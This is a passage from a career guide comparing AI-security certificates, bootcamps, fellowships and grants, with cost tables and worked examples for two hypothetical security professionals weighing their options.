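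| OSAI+ | Experienced testers | Security fundamentals, basic familiarity with LLMs | Attacks on LLMs, agents, retrieval and infrastructure | 24-hour practical, then a report |
| COAE | Testers, AI security researchers | Annual subscription | Attacks on models, data and applications; some defence | 7-day practical and a report |
| COASP | Testers, defenders, AI engineers | Two years in security, or official training | Attacks, hardening and incident response | 70 questions in 6 hours |
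| GAIPT | Testers | SEC536, until February 2027 | Prompt injection, retrieval, agents, APIs | Practical tasks |
| GAIPS | Engineers, auditors | No formal requirement | Securing LLM applications and pipelines | Practical tasks |
| SecAI+ | Security staff | 3–4 years in IT recommended, including 2 in security | Securing AI, using AI, governance | Up to 60 questions in 60 minutes |
| AAISM | Security managers | Active CISM or CISSP | Governance, risk and controls | 90 questions in 2.5 hours |

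Some of the prices below come from companies that sell training. The SecAI+ fee is from ACI Learning's *CompTIA SecAI+*, and the AAISM fees are from Destination Certification's *AAISM Certification Cost*. The COAE price is the least certain because it comes from LabList's *HTB Certified Penetration Testing Specialist*, which gives the cost of the same subscription and of an exam voucher for a different Hack The Box certificate. "Ask" marks terms to confirm before paying.

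| Certificate | Launch | One attempt | With one retake | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSAI+ | March 2026; exams from July | From $1,749, with course | Ask | OSAI never expires; the "+" lapses after 3 years |
| COAE | April 2026 | About $490, with course | About $700 | Ask |
| COASP | March 2026 | From $1,699, with course | Ask | Ask |
| GAIPT | General sale in February 2027 | Sold with SEC536; ask | Ask | Ask |
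| GAIPS | General sale in July 2026 | $999; about $9,260 with course | $1,898; about $10,160 with course | Every 4 years, $499 |
| SecAI+ | February 2026 | $359 | $718 | Every 3 years |
| AAISM | August 2025 | $509 for members, $649 for others | $968 or $1,248 | Every 3 years, plus $20 or $35 a year |

The retake totals for SecAI+ and AAISM are based on the assumption that a second attempt costs as much as the first. The AAISM figures include ISACA's $50 application fee. CIAT, a college, sells a SecAI+ course with unlimited attempts for $995. Counting exam fees alone, the course would save money only for someone who needed at least three attempts.

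The SEC545 course makes up almost 90% of the larger GAIPS price. *CAISP vs. SEC545*, which Kumar wrote for Practical DevSecOps, the seller of a rival certificate, lists the course at about $8,260. Since GIAC put GAIPS on general sale in July, candidates have been able to buy the exam without the course. An engineer who already secures LLM applications might reasonably do this, but would still need time to study. Coursera reports that candidates for GIAC's practitioner exams study for an average of 55 hours or more.

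### What a pass shows

A multiple-choice exam might include a question on which control best limits the damage from prompt injection in the furniture retailer's refund agent. A candidate who chooses a cap on refunds knows the vocabulary and the standard advice. That knowledge is reasonable to test in a manager, but it doesn't show that the candidate could find where in the code the cap belongs.

A timed practical exam tests whether candidates can carry out an attack. Someone who passes OSAI+ has found several kinds of flaw in a day, combined them to move through a network and explained the steps. But the candidate knows the examiners have planted flaws. When Ruth tests a real product, she has to choose which features to spend her two days on and decide whether an odd answer is a flaw. OffSec's decoy machines add only a little of that uncertainty.

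Neither kind of exam shows that a candidate can do research. Anthropic's Safeguards team wants people who have found new kinds of attack, and an examiner can't easily mark an attack nobody has seen before.

OffSec's rules for the exam report also fit conventional flaws better than flaws in models. OffSec wants a competent reader to be able to repeat each attack by copying and pasting the commands. That works for an exploit that succeeds every time, but an injection with a 6% success rate would usually fail on the reader's first try. The exam guide doesn't require candidates to report a success rate, so Ruth could pass without learning to measure one.

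OffSec strongly encourages candidates to use AI in the exam, and warns that those who don't will probably find it extremely hard. This is realistic, since working testers use AI too. But a pass shows what the candidate and the AI can do together, which may be more than the candidate could do in an interview without AI. As AI agents get better at breaking into networks, a pass will become weaker evidence of the candidate's own skill unless OffSec makes the exam harder.

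Exams described as "hands-on" can differ widely in how much practical work they include. GIAC presents its practical format, CyberLive, as a replacement for multiple choice, but describes the GOAA exam as a mixture of the two. Candidates have two hours for 56 questions, an average of just over two minutes each, which leaves little time to explore a system. Practical DevSecOps describes GAIPS as a practical exam with no multiple choice, but Kumar, writing for the same company, calls it multiple-choice. A buyer should ask how many tasks are practical and how long candidates have for each.

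### How quickly a syllabus ages

SANS has expanded two of its AI courses. *SEC545* has grown from three days and 11 labs to five days and 20 labs. *SEC536* grew from two days and 10 labs in a trial version to three days and 15 labs before its certificate went on general sale.

The additions to SEC545 include labs on attacking agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. People who took the earlier, shorter course missed those labs, but what they learned about poisoned documents is still useful.

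Jailbreaks probably become outdated fastest. Developers can train the next model to resist a known technique, and a success rate measured on one model may be wrong for its successor. Lessons about the surrounding system stay useful longer. For example, Ruth recommended that her assistant check a user's permissions before passing a document to the model, which works with any model. Before paying, a buyer can ask which models the labs use and when the company last updated them. A course with mostly jailbreak labs on a 2024 model would be poor value.

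Buying a course at launch has risks. People who bought OffSec's AI-300 before its release got 120 days of access from 31 March, and OffSec planned to add some modules later. The first exams were on 15 July, so those buyers had about two weeks of lab access left.

A certificate can also remain valid after the material it tested is out of date. CompTIA expects to retire the current SecAI+ exam about three years after its launch, and GIAC's certificates last four years. OffSec awards two titles for passing one exam. OSAI+ lapses after three years unless the holder completes further training or another approved step, but OSAI never expires, so employers should check when a candidate earned it.

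### Do employers want these certificates?

The issuers offer little evidence that these certificates help people get interviews. In GIAC's workforce survey, 64% of respondents said they use certification to validate cybersecurity skills. That figure covers certificates of every kind, including many that employers have known for years, so it doesn't show that anyone got an interview because of GAIPS or GOAA.

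Other claims come without figures. GIAC cited rising urgency among hiring managers when it announced its AI certificates. Kumar writes that hiring managers are "actively filtering for certified professionals", and recommends his company's own certificate, CAISP, which costs about $1,099. CIAT promises that certified people can command "exceptional compensation packages", but the same page lists the SecAI+ pass mark as unannounced, so the college seems to have promised this before anyone had passed the exam.

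ISACA doesn't publish a pass rate for AAISM, according to Open Exam Prep's *100+ Free AAISM Practice Questions*. A pass rate would show how selective the exam is, but even a low one wouldn't show that the certificate helps people get jobs. Testing that would require comparing similar applicants with and without the certificate.

Early holders make such a comparison harder. Billieres, who has written about preparing for the COAE, already had an offensive security background and a blog with plenty of his own research. If a lab hired someone like that, the main reason might be the research rather than the certificate.

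The certificates are so new that employers may not have added them to their adverts yet. CAISI's agent-security post closed in February 2026, before OSAI+, COAE or COASP existed. But the sixteen adverts don't require any older security certificates either, so timing only partly explains why the new ones are missing.

Readers can check demand for a certificate in an hour by searching a job site for its name together with their target job and region. They can open every result, discard the adverts for courses, and count separately how many employers require the certificate and how many only prefer it. The same search for a well-known certificate, such as OffSec's OSCP for penetration testers, gives a comparison. If 40 suitable adverts mention OSCP and one mentions OSAI+, a recruiter is unlikely to reject anyone for lacking OSAI+.

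### Where a certificate may still help

A certificate is most likely to help when the person reading the CV can't judge technical work. A recruiter at a large bank may not know whether Ruth's code is any good, but can recognise a qualification from OffSec. Consultancies have a similar reason to value certificates, because they must persuade clients that their testers are competent. This reasoning is plausible, but Citi, itself a large bank, listed no certificate in its advert for an offensive security analyst.

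Government contractors may have to follow formal rules on certificates. Under its DoD 8140 policy, the US Defense Department sets the qualifications for its cybersecurity roles, and a certificate counts only if the department has approved it for the role. GIAC says it designed its AI certificates with that policy in mind, but that doesn't mean they are approved. Training Camp, a training company, lists AAISM as not currently mapped to the policy. Buyers who need a certificate for this purpose can check the department's own list first.

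A supervised exam can also help testers whose best work is confidential, because they can show that they passed. It won't satisfy an employer like Anthropic, which asks for public work, because exam rules restrict what candidates may publish. OffSec bans online discussion of its exams, and Billieres left the exam scenarios out of his account to respect Hack The Box's rules. Ruth would be unable to put even an excellent OSAI+ exam report in her portfolio.

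AAISM makes sense for Colin only if he already has a CISM or CISSP and employers ask for AAISM in the jobs he wants. His largest gap is in leading assessments, and the 90-question exam won't give him practice at that.

Few people would spend $9,260 of their own money on SEC545 and its exam, but a company about to launch an AI agent might consider it a reasonable training cost. The course also earns 30 credits towards renewing other certificates, and GIAC requires 36 every four years.

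### What else could 100 hours buy?

Suppose Ruth has 100 hours and must pay for OSAI+ herself. She might spend 70 hours on the course, 20 on the exam and 10 on the report. The fee is $1,749, and she would also have to pay for a retake if she failed.

She could instead spend the time on four bug bounty investigations of 25 hours each. If each has a 15% chance of producing an accepted report, her chance of at least one is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. At $1,000 per accepted report, she would earn $600 on average, though the most likely result is that she earns nothing. The 15% is a guess, and these results depend heavily on it. At 5%, her chance of at least one accepted report falls to 19%, and at 30% it rises to 76%.

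A third possibility is an open-source tool that automates the retest Ruth recommended for her document assistant. The program would log in as each type of user, ask a set of questions and record which restricted documents reach the model. She could publish the code with results from several open-source assistants running on her own computer. About $100 should cover the computing.

| | OSAI+ | Bounty reports | Open-source tool |
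|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Costs $1,749 or more | Earns $600 on average | Costs about $100 |
| Chance of a result she can show | Her chance of passing | About 48% | High, if she keeps the project small |
| What an employer can check | That she passed | The report, if the company allows publication | The code, data and write-up |
| Gaps it helps to close | Attacking models and agents | Attacking models and agents; fraud and abuse | Measuring success rates; automating tests |

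All three take the same time, so the value of her hours doesn't affect the comparison. On average, the bounties leave her $2,349 better off than the certificate, but she has roughly an even chance of finishing with nothing to show for her work. The tool is the safest choice for a lab application and helps with two of her three largest gaps. It helps less with her largest gap, attacking models and agents, so she should keep some of the 100 hours for a contest or a practice agent.

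OSAI+ would be a better purchase for someone who struggles to study without a syllabus and a deadline. Ruth also needs public work less than most testers do, because she already has two CVEs. If her employer offers to pay for OSAI+, she should probably accept and build a smaller version of the tool afterwards. If she has to pay for it herself, she can build the tool first and buy the certificate only if the employers she applies to start asking for it.

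## Bootcamps, fellowships and funding

A research fellowship could pay Ruth for four months to produce work she can publish, unlike the report she would write for OffSec's exam. Bootcamps are shorter and teach people instead of paying them. Both types of program usually have few places, and many programs prefer applicants who worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

### Bootcamps

The AI Security Bootcamp first ran in London in August 2025. It lasted four weeks and taught security to AI safety researchers and engineers who already knew some machine learning. In the last week, participants worked with a mentor on a project, such as reproducing a major cyberattack in a controlled setting. The organisers covered all expenses.

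The second round, in Singapore in April 2026, taught AI to security professionals. It lasted seven days and had 10 to 12 places for people with at least five years of hands-on experience. They didn't need a background in AI, because the organisers supplied preparatory work. Applicants filled in a form, did a short work exercise and had a 30-minute interview. Teaching and accommodation were free, but most participants had to pay for their own travel.

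The Singapore timetable gave one day to jailbreaks, prompt injection and other attacks on LLMs. That is too little to close Ruth's largest gap, but she would need only a week's leave to attend and would meet people in the field. A cloud engineer might learn more, because other days covered isolating AI chips, designing sandboxes and securing data centres, which most AI security courses neglect.

Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* later listed another seven-day AI Security Bootcamp for experienced security professionals, this time in Las Vegas. It named BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, as the host. Applications closed on 21 June 2026.

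People without a security background can apply for the AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security*, which lasts two to six weeks. Each day covers a type of weakness and a defence. For example, participants study the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, then practise building a network that checks every request for access. The bootcamp is free, includes meals and helps some people with travel and housing. An experienced security engineer would already know much of the second week's material, but could ask about working as a teaching assistant.

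The University of Warwick invited researchers from universities, companies and governments to an eight-week summer bootcamp in 2026. Participants were expected to produce research, so it was a poor fit for someone who mainly needed to learn the basics.

### Publicly funded training

Maryland pays for residents to take SANS courses, which can cost more than $9,000 with an exam. In 2026 the state added an AI security track for people who already work in IT or cybersecurity. According to the SANS Institute (2026), participants get online training, attempts at GIAC exams, a mentor and careers help, all free. At least 60 people were expected to take part across three tracks, and applications closed on 30 June.

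SANS says more than 310 Marylanders have found cybersecurity jobs through the programme since 2018, but they took the track for beginners and career changers. The AI track is new, so nobody yet knows whether it helps a working analyst move into AI security.

SANS also runs a free national programme, the Cyber Academy, with application windows in March and August 2027. But it excludes anyone who has worked in cybersecurity, so neither Ruth nor Colin could apply. Its three courses cover general security and take about 150 hours each.

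### A fellowship alongside a job

The Heron fellowship was for experienced security professionals who couldn't leave their jobs. Heron specialises in careers and research in AI security and ran the programme with Apart Research, an AI safety research group. According to Effective Altruism's *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, the fellowship lasted four months, was mostly remote and took 8 to 30 hours a week. Small teams worked with expert advisers on a paper, an open-source prototype or a technical report. Applicants needed a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but no experience in AI.

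Apart Research asked applicants to rank three projects, explain their interest, share a work sample and say how many hours they could work each week. Applicants who couldn't share a sample had an alternative, which would help a penetration tester whose best reports belong to clients.

Fellows received $1,000 to $2,000 for each milestone. If a project had three $1,500 milestones, someone working 8 hours a week for 17 weeks would earn about $33 an hour, while someone working 30 hours a week would earn less than $9. The fellowship therefore made most sense as a paid side project. The round closed on 27 December 2025.

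### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic pays fellows to do four months of full-time research with one of its staff as a mentor. AI security is one of five tracks. Fellows can work in Berkeley, in London, or remotely from the US, Britain or Canada. In a posting for cohorts from July 2026 onwards, Anthropic offered security fellows $3,850 a week plus benefits, and about $15,000 a month for computing.

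Applicants must be fluent in Python and free to work full time. They must also already be allowed to work in one of the three countries, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. They don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine-learning experience. Selection starts with an application and a reference check, followed by technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research.

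Ruth has several of the strengths Anthropic looks for, including offensive security experience and two CVEs, but she lacks machine-learning research experience. Building the open-source tool she considered instead of taking OSAI+ would help, since Anthropic also values contributions to open-source security projects. She should also line up a referee early.

Some of the research applies AI to security. In an earlier posting, Anthropic sought people to speed up "defensive use of AI to secure code and infrastructure". Fellows in one project built AI agents that found flaws worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Another fellow's project, closer to Ruth's target job, produced a method for blocking a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of its safeguards. Ruth should ask about possible projects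 before she accepts a place.

The programme's published results have changed as it has grown:

| Source | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Posting with a January 2026 deadline | Over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Posting for cohorts from July 2026 | Over 80% in one earlier cohort | 25–50% received an offer |
| Announcement for the January 2027 cohort | Over 65% of fellows have published work | Over 35% of past fellows joined full time |

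Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, attributes the 80% figure to the first cohort, which had 10 to 15 people and lasted six months. "Over 80%" of that group is only 9 to 13 people. The 65% figure covers a programme that has had more than 200 fellows, so it is a better guide for someone applying now. The lower figure doesn't prove that results have got worse, because later fellows had only four months and some may still have unpublished papers.

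### What a mid-career engineer would gain or lose

An American security engineer who earns $180,000 a year and leaves her job for a 17-week fellowship would give up about $58,846 in salary ($180,000 × 17 ÷ 52). The stipend of $3,850 a week would pay her $65,450, or about $6,600 more.

She also gives up her bonus and her employer's pension contributions, which the table assumes are 10% and 4% of her salary. It assumes that she then spends eight weeks without pay after the fellowship.

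| Item | Effect over the period, before tax |
|---|---|
| Stipend minus salary | +$6,604 |
| Lost bonus | −$5,885 |
| Lost pension contributions | −$2,354 |
| Eight weeks without pay | −$27,692 |
| Total | −$29,327 |

Without the gap she would lose only about $1,600, so what happens afterwards matters far more than the stipend. She should ask her employer for unpaid leave before resigning. She should also ask how the stipend is taxed and which benefits come with it, since Anthropic says fellows in the original programme were not employees. The $15,000 a month for computing is a research budget, not part of her pay.

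The stipend may have risen, since Anthropic offered economics and policy fellows $4,615 a week for the January 2027 cohort. If security fellows get the same, the engineer would receive $78,455 over 17 weeks, about $19,600 more than her salary.

A fellowship can pay less than the job it might lead to. The lowest salary for Anthropic's Safeguards red-team job is $320,000, or about $104,600 over the fellowship's 17 weeks. Someone who could get that job now would give up about $39,000 by doing the fellowship first.

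### Why the offer rate doesn't measure the programme's effect

Anthropic chooses fellows for many of the qualities it wants in employees, and looks for people who would be interested in a full-time job there. Some fellows would have been hired anyway, so with a 40% offer rate, the fellowship raises a person's chance of a job at Anthropic by less than 40 percentage points.

If 40 of 100 fellows receive offers, the offer rate is 40% regardless of how many would have received one by applying for a job directly. The fellowship added 10 offers if 30 of the 100 would have, and 35 if only 5 would have.

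Anthropic could get a better estimate by following the applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 15% of them got a job at the company within a year, the fellowship's effect would be at most about 25 percentage points, and probably somewhat smaller because these applicants may have been slightly weaker candidates. Choosing fellows at random from equally good finalists would remove that problem.

The earlier fellows may also have had little in common with a security engineer. The programme began with AI safety research and later added a separate security track, so the 40% figure is based mostly on fellows outside that track. In a cohort of 12, three more offers would raise the offer rate from 25% to 50%.

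The rate also leaves out the applicants Anthropic turned down. If the company accepted 5% of applicants and made offers to 40% of those, an applicant would have a 2% chance of getting a job offer this way. The 5% is made up, but the true figure could easily be low. USC Viterbi (2026), an American engineering school, advertised the January cohort to new graduates, so mid-career engineers are also competing with new graduates.

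Still, the fellowship probably helps some people. Ruth has no research record, and Anthropic would learn more about her from four months of work with one of its mentors than from an interview. She would probably also finish with something to publish, which would help her with other employers. The offer rate doesn't count fellows who took jobs elsewhere.

### Astra, MATS and other safety fellowships

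Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, recruits for the Anthropic fellowship and runs its own, Astra. Astra lasts five months, takes place in Berkeley and pays $8,400 a month, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. Fellows doing machine-learning research also get about $15,000 a month for computing. Constellation helps international applicants with visas, so Astra may suit people who can't apply to Anthropic's programme. But the engineer on $180,000 would earn $42,000 over the five months, $33,000 less than their salary.

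Astra has become less obviously suited to security engineers. An earlier call for applicants, reposted as *Astra Fellowship*, listed AI security engineering and research among its subjects. The round that began in September 2026 has two streams. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* covers machine-learning research on subjects such as AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is untrustworthy. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* asks for strong familiarity with catastrophic risks. Colin, who has spent four years assessing a bank's suppliers, doesn't have that. A hardware specialist interested in verification could still find a suitable mentor in that stream, where mentors include researchers from RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

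Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety. This figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's offer rate, because applicants already want such jobs and Constellation picks the strongest. The 87% of SANS academy graduates who find a cybersecurity job within a year also passed a competitive selection.

Participants' accounts show how a fellowship can lead to a job. Michael Chen worked with METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, during Astra. He joined its policy team straight afterwards and says the fellowship led directly to the job. Aryan Bhatt's work with his mentor at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, eventually led to a job there, and he now runs a team. The testimonials are all favourable, as expected, because Constellation chose them for a page advertising Astra. An applicant would learn more by asking for the names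 of two former fellows with a security background, including one who didn't find a job in the field.

MATS, another research fellowship, matches people with mentors who each set their own agenda. For its winter 2026 round, MATS listed systems security as a subject and Kristian Rönn, co-founder of the start-up Lucid Computing, as one of the mentors in that area. Applicants should read each mentor's description, because the work varies by mentor.

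SPAR also organises research by project. Its spring 2026 list included a project on how to monitor AI chip production under an international agreement, which could suit someone from hardware security. Another project tested a way of training models to resist jailbreaks and would need more machine learning knowledge.

OpenAI has started a similar scheme for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline* lists safety evaluation, robustness and methods that protect privacy among the scheme's subjects. Fellows have a mentor and must produce substantial research, such as a paper or a dataset.

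### Applying for 2027

As of early December 2026, few of these programmes have firm dates for new applications.

| Programme | Who it suits | Length and place | Money | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Bootcamp | Experienced security professionals | 7 days; Singapore, then Las Vegas | Teaching and accommodation free in Singapore | Las Vegas round closed 21 June 2026 |
| Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security | People new to security | 2–6 weeks, in person | Free, with meals | Interest form for future rounds |
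| Maryland AI security track | Maryland IT and security staff | Summer 2026 to spring 2027, online | Free | Closed 30 June 2026 |
| SANS Cyber Academy | People who have never worked in security | About 9 months, online | Free | March and August 2027 |
| Heron | Experienced security professionals | 4 months part time, mostly remote | $1,000–2,000 per milestone | Last listed round closed 27 December 2025 |
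| Anthropic Fellows, security | Python programmers who want to do research | 4 months; Berkeley, London or remote | $3,850 a week in 2026 | January cohort closed 18 October; later ones rolling |
| Astra | People concerned about catastrophic risk | 5 months, Berkeley | $8,400 a month | Interest form for the next cohort |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Researchers with strong technical skills | September 2026 to February 2027 | Ask | Closed 3 May 2026 |

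Anthropic is the best immediate prospect for an experienced security engineer because it runs several cohorts a year and reviews applications as they arrive. Astra and OpenAI both closed applications in early May for programmes starting in September. If they keep to that timetable, anyone who hopes to start in autumn 2027 should have a work sample and referees ready by about March.

### Grants and careers advice

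People who need time to retrain but don't fit a programme can apply for a grant from Coefficient Giving's fund for career development and transitions. Chaver, who works there, recommends it to people who think they can contribute but don't yet have a project or job in mind, and to people preparing to start an organisation. Those with a substantial project ready can apply to Coefficient Giving's AI governance programme instead.

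Chaver also recommends Heron's advisers, who specialise in information security careers. 80,000 Hours offers free one-to-one advice on a wider range of careers. Applicants can ask either organisation which employers have recently hired people with their background, since named employers are easier to check than general encouragement.

These organisations mainly want to prevent catastrophes, so a cryptographer who wants six months to design a way of checking what AI chips are doing has a plausible case for a grant. An engineer who wants to spend that time learning to protect the furniture retailer's refund agent probably doesn't, even though a company might pay well for that skill.

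Several of these sources are connected, so their advice may not be independent. Coefficient Giving funded the London bootcamp. Chaver and Zabel, who co-wrote the 2019 post on security careers, are Astra mentors. Someone considering a career change should also talk to a security manager outside this network, preferably one who has hired for an AI team.

### Who should apply for jobs instead

A fellowship suits someone who wants to do research, has little to show an employer and can manage a few months of uncertainty. It also lets them find out whether they enjoy research before committing to it. Ruth fits this description fairly well, but she already nearly meets the requirements for some jobs. She could apply for the Anthropic fellowship and red-team jobs at the same time, while building her portfolio in the evenings.

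An experienced cloud, infrastructure or hardware engineer is usually better off applying for jobs first. The labs' infrastructure jobs require little or no AI knowledge, so a fellowship would mostly delay a better salary. Chaver similarly recommends applying to organisations that already work on the neglected problems ahead of seeking a grant. A week-long bootcamp could still help such an engineer prepare for interviews.

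People who need a visa may also have a better chance with a job than with a fellowship, because Anthropic sponsors visas for many employees but not for fellows.

Colin has little reason to apply for any of the technical programmes, because he can practise leading assessments at the bank while earning his salary.
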